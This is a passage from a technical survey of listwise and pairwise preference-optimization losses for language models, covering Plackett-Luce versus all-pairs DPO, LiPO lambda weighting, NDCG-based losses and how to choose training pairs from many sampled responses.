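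The $K^4$ inside the square root multiplies the first bound by 16 for four responses and by 81 for nine. The real error can't grow this way, since a ranking of nine responses contains a ranking of any four of them and can hardly be less informative. An upper bound only guarantees that the error is no larger. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of the ranking estimator is loose, and they didn't need a tighter one because they assume $K$ is small.

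A rough count suggests how such a factor can arise. The error depends on how noisy the gradient is and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Splitting the ranking into pairs produces about K²/2 terms, which increase the noise and the curvature together, so K cancels. The ranking loss has only K−1 stages. If a proof allows for noise from about K²/2 pairs that could all err in the same direction, but counts the curvature of only about one stage, a factor of order $K^4$ remains. Under Plackett-Luce, however, the errors at different stages are uncorrelated and every stage adds curvature, so longer rankings should reduce the error.

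The ranking estimator uses the actual probability of the observed ranking, so under standard conditions no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance as the amount of data grows without limit. The split estimator does somewhat worse because it treats overlapping pairs as independent evidence.

The size of this loss is easy to calculate when many labelers rank the same K responses and all the responses are equally good. The split estimator's efficiency, meaning the ranking estimator's variance divided by its own, is then

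$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}, \qquad H_K = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K.$$

| Responses (K) | Efficiency of splitting into all pairs |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 9 | 88% |
| 16 | 84% |
| 200 | 77% |

With four responses, 100 rankings split into pairs are about as informative as 94 whole rankings. The efficiency never falls below 75% for lists of any length. Both figures assume responses of equal quality and would differ otherwise.

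Zhu and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern. They drew the features and true weights at random in three dimensions and compared the estimators on 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both estimators' errors shrank with more data, but the ranking estimator's error was smaller, by a wider margin with nine responses. The simulation mainly confirms the mathematics, because a language model has billions of parameters rather than three, and real labelers may not follow Plackett-Luce.

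### Which pairs give the right answer

Statisticians originally split rankings into pairs to save computation. Soufiani, Parkes and Xia report in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* that this can be much faster than fitting the full likelihood, with comparable accuracy. They and others worked out when an estimate from pairs is *consistent*, meaning it converges on the true values as the data grow.

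A ranking can be split into pairs because, under Plackett-Luce, the odds of A ranking above B are the same whether a labeler compares only those two or ranks them among twenty others. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) explains that pairs from a full ranking can therefore be treated as Bradley-Terry data, although this ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

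This holds for the full set of pairs but not for every selection. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives an exact condition for Plackett-Luce. If a selection pairs the response picked at some stage of the ranking with any response ranked below it, the selection must include all such pairs for that stage and weight them equally. The weights may differ between stages.

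Suppose a labeler ranks three responses, and A is twice as likely as B or C to come first. The true odds of A beating B are 2 to 1. Each way of selecting pairs leads to the following estimate, even with unlimited rankings:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Estimated odds of A over B |
|---|---:|
| All three | 2 to 1 |
| Best with each of the others | 2 to 1 |
| Second with third | 2 to 1 |
| Each response with the next one down | 5 to 3 |
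| Best with worst | 3 to 1 |

Pairing the best response with the worst exaggerates the difference between two responses, A and B, because it uses only the rankings that put them at opposite ends. In a ranking of three, a strong response is unlikely to come last because it would have to lose twice.

Of the one-pair datasets described earlier, Zephyr's pairs the best response with a random other one, which gives the right odds on average. The LLM-jp-4 recipe pairs the best with the worst, which overstates them. Overstating the odds may be a mild fault for DPO, since A still comes out ahead in the example and the larger gap moves the policy further from the reference model, much as a smaller $\beta$ would. It also matters mainly for human rankings, because a reward model that always ranks the same responses in the same order has no underlying odds to recover.

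In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Soufiani, Chen and colleagues had earlier estimated Plackett-Luce qualities by breaking complete rankings into pairs. Some other models of how labelers err allow less choice in which pairs to use, and Soufiani, Parkes and Xia give a condition under which using every pair is the only consistent method.

Incomplete rankings are harder to split into pairs. Suppose a labeler sorts four responses into a top two and a bottom two without ordering either group, and A is again twice as likely as any other response to be picked first. Pairing each top response with each bottom one gives odds of A over B of 7 to 3, when they should be 2 to 1. Khetan and Oh avoid such errors by looking for a *separator*, a response the labeler has placed below one known group and above another. They pair the separator only with the responses below it. On survey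 data about sushi preferences, their method had a smaller error than the earlier method of Soufiani, Chen and colleagues. When the rankings were complete, all the methods did well.

### Adding a similar response

Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another don't depend on what else is in the list. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Splitting the ranking relies on this assumption, which is often wrong for text.

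*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model guessing someone's favorite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. If "feline" is added as a third answer, cat lovers split their votes between "cat" and "feline", and "dog" still gets half. But a model that satisfies the independence assumption and treats the three answers as equally good must give each a third.

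They show that this can reverse what a reward model learns. Their experiment used a single prompt asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, picking its favorite answer as someone who wanted a concise answer in 30% of cases and as someone who wanted to learn more in 70%. It chose an answer written by GPT-4 about 70% of the time, however many answers it saw.

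Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 800 choices between two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. They trained another on 800 choices among four answers, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 new pairs, the first model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, which was the best it could do given how much the labelers disagreed. The second was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's.

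The uneven mixture produces this result. Of the four answers, the one from GPT-3.5 wins 30% of the choices, and the three from GPT-4 share the other 70%, or about 23% each. Because the loss compares individual answers, the reward model learns to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher and predicts that it will win 56% of direct comparisons. Each GPT-4 answer would score higher only if the three together won more than 75% of the choices. With two answers from each source, each GPT-4 answer would win 35% of the choices and each GPT-3.5 answer 15%, so the reward model would learn the right order.

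In a simulation, Xu and colleagues found the same effect with DPO. Of the population, 60% preferred one type of message, and the starting model already wrote that type 80% of the time. When labelers chose between two messages, DPO learned to write the majority's type. With larger sets it learned to write the other type almost exclusively. They prove that this happens, as data grow, whenever the share of people who prefer the first type is below

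$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta-\zeta^{K}}{1-\zeta^{K}-(1-\zeta)^{K}},$$

where $\zeta$ is the share of that type in the starting model's output. $F$ is the average share of the first type in sets that contain both types. For $\zeta = 0.8$ it is 50% with two messages, 66% with four and 79% with sixteen. So the more often a model already writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be for training to recognize it. This is a realistic worry for DPO data, because K responses sampled from one model are often variations on the same answer.

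Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might be more robust, but warn that it could have other flaws. It wouldn't have helped in their own experiment. A winning GPT-3.5 answer forms three pairs with GPT-4 answers, while a winning GPT-4 answer forms only one with the GPT-3.5 answer. Each choice therefore yields an average of 0.9 pairs that favor GPT-3.5 over GPT-4 and 0.7 that favor GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5 again wins 56% of the pairs between the two models.

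The experiment recorded only each labeler's favorite, and a complete ranking would have changed the result. Suppose that the labelers who want information rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer, and the others rank all three below it. Each GPT-4 answer then beats the GPT-3.5 answer in 70% of rankings, and the all-pairs loss learns that proportion correctly. Plackett-Luce also learns the right order, but it predicts that GPT-4 will win 80% of the time. Plackett-Luce has a slight advantage when the independence assumption holds, but the all-pairs loss is more accurate here, where the assumption fails. The choice of loss still matters much less than whether labelers give a complete ranking or only a favorite, though a complete ranking takes more judging.

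## LiPO: weighting the pairs by their effect on the ranking

The all-pairs loss and the Plackett-Luce loss use only the order of the responses, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a loss from web search that keeps every pair but weights each one. A pair's weight depends on how much the two responses differ in quality and on where the policy currently ranks them.

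### Responses as search results

*Learning to rank* is the field that trains search engines to score and sort documents. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the query, the K responses as the documents, and DPO's score $s$ as the document's score. People or a reward model also give each response a rating $\psi$ between 0 and 1. Any loss that compares K ratings with K scores can then train the policy.

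These losses come in three families. A *pointwise* loss compares each score with that response's own rating. A *pairwise* loss compares two scores at a time, and a *listwise* loss depends on the whole list.

| Family | Loss in web search | Preference methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | squared error, or cross-entropy on each response | none of those discussed here |
| Pairwise | logistic loss (RankNet) | DPO on all pairs |
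| Pairwise | hinge loss (RankSVM) | SLiC, RRHF |
| Listwise | ListMLE | Plackett-Luce DPO, PRO |
| Listwise | softmax cross-entropy (ListNet) | NCE |
| Listwise | LambdaLoss | LiPO-λ |

SLiC and RRHF appeared in 2023, around the same time as DPO. SLiC learns from single pairs, while RRHF compares every pair in a list ranked by a reward model. Both use a hinge loss, which Liu and colleagues write with DPO's scores as $\max(0,\ 1-(s_{\text{better}}-s_{\text{worse}}))$. This loss pushes two responses apart with constant force until the better one scores 1 higher than the other. In the earlier example, where A, B, C and D had scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.0, the hinge loss would not push A and D any further apart, and it would push the other five pairs equally hard. DPO's logistic loss never stops pushing a pair entirely, and here it would push hardest on the reversed pair, B and C.

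Pointwise losses fit the problem badly. With squared error, a response rated 0.1 has a target score of 0.1, so training makes a poor response slightly more likely than under the reference model. The gap between the scores of the best and worst responses also can't usefully grow beyond 1.

Liu and colleagues mainly criticize the existing pairwise and listwise methods for discarding the ratings. Three responses rated 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produce the same loss as three rated 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order of the second three may be little more than noise.

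### The lambda weight

Search engineers often measure a ranking by its *discounted cumulative gain*, or DCG. Each response contributes a gain, which depends on its rating, multiplied by a discount, which depends on its position:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} G_i\, d(p_i), \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1, \qquad d(p) = \frac{1}{\log(1+p)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of response $i$ when the responses are sorted by their current scores. With natural logarithms, the discounts for the first four positions are 1.443, 0.910, 0.721 and 0.621. (Another base would multiply them all by the same constant.) The discount drops steeply after the first position because people often read only the top of a page of search results.

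Suppose responses $i$ and $j$ trade places. Their contribution to DCG changes from $G_i d(p_i) + G_j d(p_j)$ to $G_i d(p_j) + G_j d(p_i)$, and nothing else in the list moves. The size of the change is the *lambda weight*:

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot |d(p_i) - d(p_j)|.$$

LiPO-λ multiplies each pair's DPO loss by this weight and adds up the results:

$$\ell = -\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

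The idea comes from the 2006 paper by Burges, Ragno and Le that also made RankNet faster. DCG has no useful gradient, because positions change only when two scores cross. The logistic loss does have one, and the weights give more influence to the pairs that affect DCG most. Setting every weight to 1 gives the all-pairs loss again.

Suppose A, B, C and D have ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Their gains are 0.866, 0.516, 0.320 and 0.072. The policy currently sorts them as A, C, B, D.

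| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in discount | Lambda weight | Share of the weighted loss | Share of the all-pairs loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B | 0.350 | 0.721 | 0.253 | 17% | 12% |
| A, C | 0.547 | 0.532 | 0.291 | 28% | 16% |
| A, D | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.652 | 38% | 10% |
| B, C | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.037 | 6% | 29% |
| B, D | 0.444 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 5% | 19% |
| C, D | 0.248 | 0.289 | 0.072 | 6% | 14% |

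The only pair in the wrong order, B and C, has the smallest weight. Their ratings are close and they are in the second and third positions, so swapping them would raise DCG by only 0.037, from 1.957 to 1.994. If the policy had instead reversed A and B at the top of the list, that pair's weight would be 0.187, five times as much. The policy already ranks A and D correctly, but that pair has the largest weight because swapping them would lower DCG the most.

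The weights can reverse the direction in which a response moves. The next table shows the net push on each response, with the lambda weights scaled to average 1.

| Response | Push from the all-pairs loss | Push with lambda weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | +0.980 | +1.648 |
| B | +0.739 | −0.161 |
| C | −0.646 | −0.505 |
| D | −1.073 | −0.982 |

The all-pairs loss raises B, the second-best response, whereas the weighted loss lowers it slightly, because the pair B loses to A outweighs the pairs it wins against C and D. The weighted loss lowers C faster than B, so it still corrects their order, but only about a quarter as quickly as the all-pairs loss does.

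### What the emphasis on the top neglects

The concentration is easier to see in longer lists. Suppose eight responses have evenly spaced ratings and the policy already ranks them correctly. The seven pairs that include the top response make up a quarter of the 28 pairs but carry 67% of the weight, while the six pairs within the bottom half carry 1.4%. The pair made up of the best and worst responses has about 350 times the weight of the pair made up of the worst two.

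This makes sense if the ratings are noisy. If a reward model rates two mediocre responses 0.42 and 0.38, the difference is very weak evidence that the first is better, but the all-pairs loss would give that pair full weight. Lambda weights also reduce the influence of prompts whose responses are about equally good. In Liu and colleagues' example of two lists of three responses, the pair of best and worst responses gets about 50 times as much weight in the list with widely spread ratings as in the other. This is a substantial change from InstructGPT's loss, which gave every prompt the same weight, and it depends on the ratings being on a comparable scale across prompts.

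The case for the discount is weaker for chat than for search. A chat user normally sees one response, drawn at random, rather than a ranked list. The first position also goes to the response with the highest score, meaning the one whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model, and this isn't necessarily the response the policy is most likely to write. Lambda weighting puts little emphasis on the differences among mediocre answers, which might be worth learning if the model mostly writes such answers. Whether this helps or hurts has to be tested.

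### LiPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer requests from the helpfulness part of AnthropicHH, also called HH-RLHF. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the starting model. A reward model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair, and each response's rating was its average probability of winning. They also trained the pairwise methods on every pair, so the DPO baseline uses the all-pairs loss rather than a single pair per prompt.

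The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the dataset's reference answer. One judge was the reward model that had supplied the ratings, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google language model.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, reward model | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squared error | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
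| Pointwise cross-entropy | 64.14 | 49.28 | 71.35 | 25.72 |
| Softmax (NCE) | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| All-pairs DPO | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

Fitting the ranking as a whole did not beat training on all its pairs. Plackett-Luce DPO scored lower than all-pairs DPO in three of the four columns and 0.04 points higher in the fourth. The softmax loss, which is also listwise, did far worse than either. Liu and colleagues suggest this loss suits data in which most ratings are zero, such as records of which search result people clicked. It trains the model to match each response's share of the total rating, so when eight plausible responses have similar ratings, it probably stops separating them early.

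LiPO-λ came first in every column. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it led all-pairs DPO by 3.1 points on AnthropicHH and 1.2 points on TL;DR, but only the AnthropicHH lead is well outside the error margins. The reward model's scores are less independent, because Liu and colleagues also used them to choose which version of each trained model to keep.

The LiPO paper tested which part of the weight mattered by holding constant the difference in gain, then the difference in discount, then both. The full weight did best on both datasets. In tests on TL;DR with different list lengths, most losses gave better results with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists got longer. Some of the benefit of longer lists must come from the additional text, since a list of eight contains four times as many responses as a pair.

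LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO shrank on AnthropicHH but not on TL;DR when Liu and colleagues trained a larger policy, an 11-billion-parameter T5. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the T5's TL;DR summaries beat the reference 83.8% of the time after training with LiPO-λ and 82.4% after training with all-pairs DPO, a lead of 1.4 points. On AnthropicHH, the win rates were 69.8% and 68.8%, so the lead fell from 3.1 points with the smaller policy to 1 point.

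Human raters saw one output from each of three models, without knowing which was which, and chose the best or declared no preference.

| Test | All-pairs DPO | Plackett-Luce DPO | LiPO-λ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TL;DR, 770 million parameters | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| AnthropicHH, 770 million parameters | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| TL;DR, 11 billion parameters | 25% | 19% | 27% |

The large lead in the first row almost disappears in the third. Average quality ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, were also close. For the larger model, they were 3.86 for all-pairs DPO and 3.90 for LiPO-λ.

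Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on 2,600 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, each with three responses that people had ranked. Because these data have no ratings, they converted the ranks into evenly spaced ratings, which don't show how much better one response is than another. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, all-pairs DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce DPO 23.5%. With only 155 test prompts, LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

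LiPO doesn't reduce the quadratic growth in labeling work, because the reward model compared all 28 pairs instead of scoring each of the eight responses. By a rough count, having an 11-billion-parameter model compare 28 pairs takes more than ten times as much computation as one training pass of T5-large over eight responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the quadratic growth, but point out that labeling happens only once, before training, and suggest estimating the ratings from a subset of the comparisons. During training, the weights add only a few operations per pair.

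### Training on NDCG itself

DCG is hard to compare across prompts, because a list of good responses has a higher DCG than a list of bad ones, however each is ordered. *Normalized* DCG, or NDCG, divides a list's DCG by the DCG of its ideal order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. In the example, the policy's NDCG is 1.957/1.994, or 0.981. Even the reversed order, D, C, B, A, would have an NDCG of 0.654.

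Lambda weights improve NDCG indirectly. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, instead train on a smooth approximation of it. Their method, PPA, replaces the sort with a *soft sort*, in which each position holds a mixture of responses. The share of response $j$ in position $i$ is

$$P_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j - \sum_{k}|s_j - s_k|}{T}\right).$$

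The softmax turns the K values for a position into shares that add up to one. The multiplier K+1−2i falls from positive at the first position to negative at the last, so it favors high scores near the top of the ranking and low scores near the bottom. The sum of distances matters most in the middle, where it favors responses whose scores are close to the others. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the shares are spread, and as it approaches zero the mixture becomes an ordinary sort.

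For the four responses with $T = 1$, the first position is 51% A, 34% C, 10% B and 4% D. The shares within each position add up to 100%, but A's shares across the four positions add up to only 85%, so A's gain would count too little. PPA corrects this by alternately rescaling each response's shares and each position's shares until both add up to 100%, which raises A's share of the first position to 58%. Multiplying the shares by the gains gives an average gain for each position, from first to last, of 0.645, 0.493, 0.359 and 0.276. With the usual discounts, the approximate NDCG is 0.91, and unlike the true value of 0.981, it changes smoothly with every score.

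All this takes very little time compared with running the model, but the amount of arithmetic still grows quadratically with K, because the soft sort produces a K-by-K table, which PPA rescales up to 50 times. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in training time between pairwise and listwise losses on lists of the same length.

They tested the losses on lists of eight UltraFeedback responses, some from the original dataset and some from a Llama 3 model, with ratings from a reward model. The figures for Mistral-7B come from an earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. Each figure is a win rate against the model before preference training, judged either by a separate preference model or by GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

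| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, preference model | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, preference model | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, preference model | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All-pairs DPO | 63.8 | 57.2 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 73.0 | 59.6 |
| Hinge | 63.3 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 72.8 | 60.2 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 63.0 | 57.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 72.5 | 59.8 |
| Lambda weights | 62.3 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 60.4 |
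| PPA | 64.3 | 61.6 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 61.3 |

PPA beat all-pairs DPO in five of the six columns. Its lead was 4 to 5 points on AlpacaEval for the first two models and under 2 points in the other three wins, which could easily be due to chance. For all three models, lambda weighting did worse than all-pairs DPO when the preference model was the judge and better on AlpacaEval. So LiPO's clear win in its own experiments was not repeated here, and the ranking of the losses depends on the judge. Human raters preferred PPA to all-pairs DPO 55% of the time, but 20 raters judged only 300 pairs across three such comparisons, too few to distinguish 55% from an even split.

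Zhao and colleagues attribute PPA's advantage to better ranking. They show that the average pairwise loss can fall below its starting value of log 2 while the order is still wrong. In the four-response example, the average is 0.524 even though B and C are reversed. Their proof that NDCG training corrects more pairs is less convincing, because it assumes that such training is at least as likely as DPO to give the better response the higher score.

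The PPA experiments suggest that NDCG isn't quite the right target. Lowering the temperature makes the approximation more accurate but the trained model worse. An exact sort has stretches with no gradient, and it forces an order on responses that are almost equally good. Replacing the gain $2^{\psi}-1$ with the plain rating $\psi$ made little difference. Perhaps PPA works mainly because its loss is smooth, accounts for the ratings, and puts less weight on the lower positions.

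Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) used a similar approach with a different soft sort in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (later retitled *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*). Their method, DRPO, passes the scores through a fixed series of comparisons between neighbors, each of which partly swaps the two scores. They added responses to AnthropicHH to make lists of eight and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the preferred response in the dataset.

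| Loss | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Qwen1.5-1.8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 28.3 | 47.6 |
| All-pairs DPO | 33.9 | 56.2 |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 35.7 | 55.1 |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6 | 63.0 |
| DRPO | 42.8 | 69.1 |

DRPO beats all-pairs DPO by 9 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger, but it changes both the loss and the score. It uses an NDCG loss and replaces DPO's score with the average log-probability per token, plus an adjustment that requires a better response to win by a margin that grows with the difference in rank. When Zhou and colleagues put DPO's score back, the smaller model's win rate fell from 42.8% to 38.3%, so about half of its lead came from the new score. The remaining 4.4 points are only slightly larger than the reported uncertainty of 3.4 points on the 38.3% figure.

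They also report that NDCG and win rate rose together during training. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, since most measures of quality improve as training goes on. In Haldar and colleagues' results, the loss that ranked responses better than pairwise DPO had the lowest win rates, which is a reason for caution.

### Ordering only the top of the list

A simpler way to emphasize the top is to stop ranking partway down. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, keep only the first $m$ stages of the Plackett-Luce model:

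$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

The best $m$ responses (K in the original notation) must be in the right order and ahead of all the others, which have no order among themselves. With four responses, $m = 1$ specifies only the best one, and $m = 3$ gives the full ranking.

Cai and colleagues developed the method for product search and recommendation, where people look only at the first few items and seldom give reliable feedback on the others. The number of relevant products varies by query, so they set $m$ for each query to the number of candidates to which the model gives a value above a threshold. Training starts with queries that have a small $m$ and moves on to longer orderings.

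For chat, the evidence on discarding the order of the lower-ranked responses is mixed. PRO lost less than a point when Song and colleagues kept only its first stage, but their lists had just three responses. When Zhao and colleagues calculated NDCG over only the top four positions in lists of eight, the win rate for Qwen2-0.5B fell from 64.3% to 61.9%, about what PPA achieved with lists of four. The model had apparently been learning something useful from the lower half of the list. Setting $m = 1$ also brings back the problem in the Oppenheimer experiment, where a reward model trained only on labelers' favorites learned the wrong order.

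The loss can also handle unreliable rankings without discarding any positions. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) study listwise training when the ranking is uncertain, whereas earlier work on robustness dealt mainly with pairs.

Datasets such as UltraFeedback rate each response on four qualities, which can produce four different rankings of the same responses. A developer can compute a listwise loss for each ranking and add the losses together, giving truthfulness a larger weight, for example. This takes no extra model passes, because all four losses use the same K scores.

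## Keeping one pair out of hundreds: which pair to train on

LiPO's weights concentrate training on a few pairs. Training on a single pair per prompt gives every other pair a weight of zero. It takes two policy passes per prompt however many responses there are, so the quadratic growth disappears from training. The result depends on how the developer picks the pair. On average, a random pair gives the same gradient as the all-pairs loss, but with more noise. Picking the pair by reward changes what the model learns.

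### A pair drawn at random

Suppose a developer draws one of a prompt's pairs, each with equal probability. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be the gradient of that pair's loss, and $g_{\text{all}}$ the gradient of the loss averaged over all the prompt's pairs. Averaged over the possible draws, $g_{\text{pair}}$ equals $g_{\text{all}}$. Leng and colleagues use this fact to split the variance into two parts, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over all prompts:

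$$E\|g_{\text{pair}}-\bar g\|^2 = E\|g_{\text{all}}-\bar g\|^2 + E\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{all}}\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the variation from prompt to prompt, which affects both methods. The second is the extra noise from using one pair. It can't be negative, so a random pair is never less noisy than the full set. Leng and colleagues state this for a group of good responses and a group of bad ones, but the same argument covers a full ranking.

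In the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, the average pushes over the six pairs are +0.163, +0.123, −0.108 and −0.179. If the pair drawn is C and D, training on it raises C by 0.354, although the all-pairs loss lowers C. The typical error of one random pair is about 1.7 times as large as the average push.

Each update averages over many prompts, which reduces the extra noise from keeping only one pair per prompt. With 128 prompts per update, the typical size of that noise falls by a factor of about 11. It can still matter, though, since Leng and colleagues got better results from whole groups than from one pair per prompt.

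### Best against worst

When a reward model has scored the responses, developers usually pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. This leaves B and C out of training. The quality gap between the paired responses also tends to widen as K grows, because a larger set is likely to include both better and worse responses. The recipe in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* pairs responses this way, but drops pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

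In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rule still works with more responses. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of two Llama models with 8 billion parameters and two Mistral models with 7 billion. A reward model scored the responses, and they used DPO to train each model on its own best and worst ones. The main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 model.

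Of the four models, one fluctuated, one improved slightly before declining, and two mostly got worse. The table gives the figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a later run with 400 responses. The middle column shows the average reward gap between the best and worst responses, in standard deviations (SD), assuming rewards follow a normal distribution.

| Responses per prompt | Expected reward gap | Win rate |
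|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | – | 23.75% |
| 2 | 1.1 SD | 31.86% |
| 5 | 2.3 SD | 45.23% |
| 20 | 3.7 SD | 46.88% |
| 60 | 4.6 SD | 42.98% |
| 400 | 5.9 SD | 42.01% |

The row for two responses also shows how a random pair performs, because two responses drawn at random from 200 are statistically the same as two new samples. Picking the best and worst of only five did 13 points better. Xiao and colleagues didn't test the all-pairs loss, but it has the same average gradient as a random pair, so with responses from a single model, much of its training may also go to pairs of similar quality.

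### Seven positions and 21 pairs

To look for a better pair, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 200 rewards for each prompt. They then kept seven responses: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those with rewards closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven positions form 21 pairs. They built one dataset from each pair of positions, with one preference pair per prompt, and trained four models on each dataset, for a total of 84 trained models.

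The best results usually came from choosing the response at mean + 2 SD and rejecting the one at mean − 2 SD. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points above the usual rule with five responses. Rejecting the response at mean + 1 SD instead, which is too close to the chosen one, gave only 34.63%. None of the 84 models did worse than before training.

Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairs on this model with 400 responses per prompt:

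| Rejected response | Win rate with the highest reward as chosen | Win rate with mean + 2 SD as chosen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.42% | – |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| Mean | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| Lowest reward | 42.01% | 39.35% |

In the table, when the highest-reward response is the chosen one, the win rate is nearly the same for any rejected response from the mean down to mean − 2 SD. Differences of a point are too small to mean much with 805 questions and one training run per pair. The win rate is clearly lower when the rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one, or is the very worst. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that rejecting the response at mean − 2 SD is crucial.

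### Why the worst response is a poor choice

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Pairs of the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. Their theoretical argument is that the highest and lowest of $K$ normally distributed rewards lie roughly $\sqrt{2\log K}$ standard deviations from the mean, so the gap between them keeps growing with $K$. If this gap is put into DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$ approaches zero, which leaves little to learn except the peculiarities of outliers.

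One problem with this argument is that DPO's loss uses the policy's own scores, not the reward model's. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that every pair starts with the same weight, which falls only as the policy learns to separate the two responses. A large reward gap can matter only indirectly, by making the responses easier to separate. The low training loss suggests that this happens.

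The size of the reward gap doesn't explain the results with 400 responses either. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about 3 SD from the mean, so two of the pairs in the table have nearly the same gap, about 5 SD. Training on the highest reward paired with mean − 2 SD gives a win rate of 49.09%, while training on mean + 2 SD paired with the lowest reward gives 39.35%.

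So the problem seems to be the worst response itself. Perhaps the worst of 400 responses fails in some rare and obvious way, such as repeating itself or breaking off. Training against it would teach the model to avoid a mistake it rarely makes. This is a guess, but it would explain why the loss falls so easily while the answers improve less.

### Best of many, worst of five

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all K responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. With K = 5, this is the same as the usual rule. As K rose from 5 to 200, the win rate rose for all four models, though the gains shrank in some cases and Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200 responses. With a different reward model, this model improved and then leveled off.

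Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five responses as a stand-in for the response at mean − 2 SD. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 SD below the mean, and it falls below mean − 2 SD only 11% of the time. The rule probably works because any ordinary response that is clearly worse than the chosen one will do.

The evidence for the rule comes from chat prompts and from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rule also shifts computation from training to sampling, since 200 responses to each of 60,000 prompts means generating and scoring 12 million texts. Changing the loss may improve results with less computation. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, had already reached 53.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five responses per prompt, more than any of these DPO runs. Xiao and colleagues got 44.6% from SimPO when they trained it on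 the best and worst of 400 responses, so the usual rule of pairing the best with the worst appears to fail for SimPO too.

### When the responses come from different models

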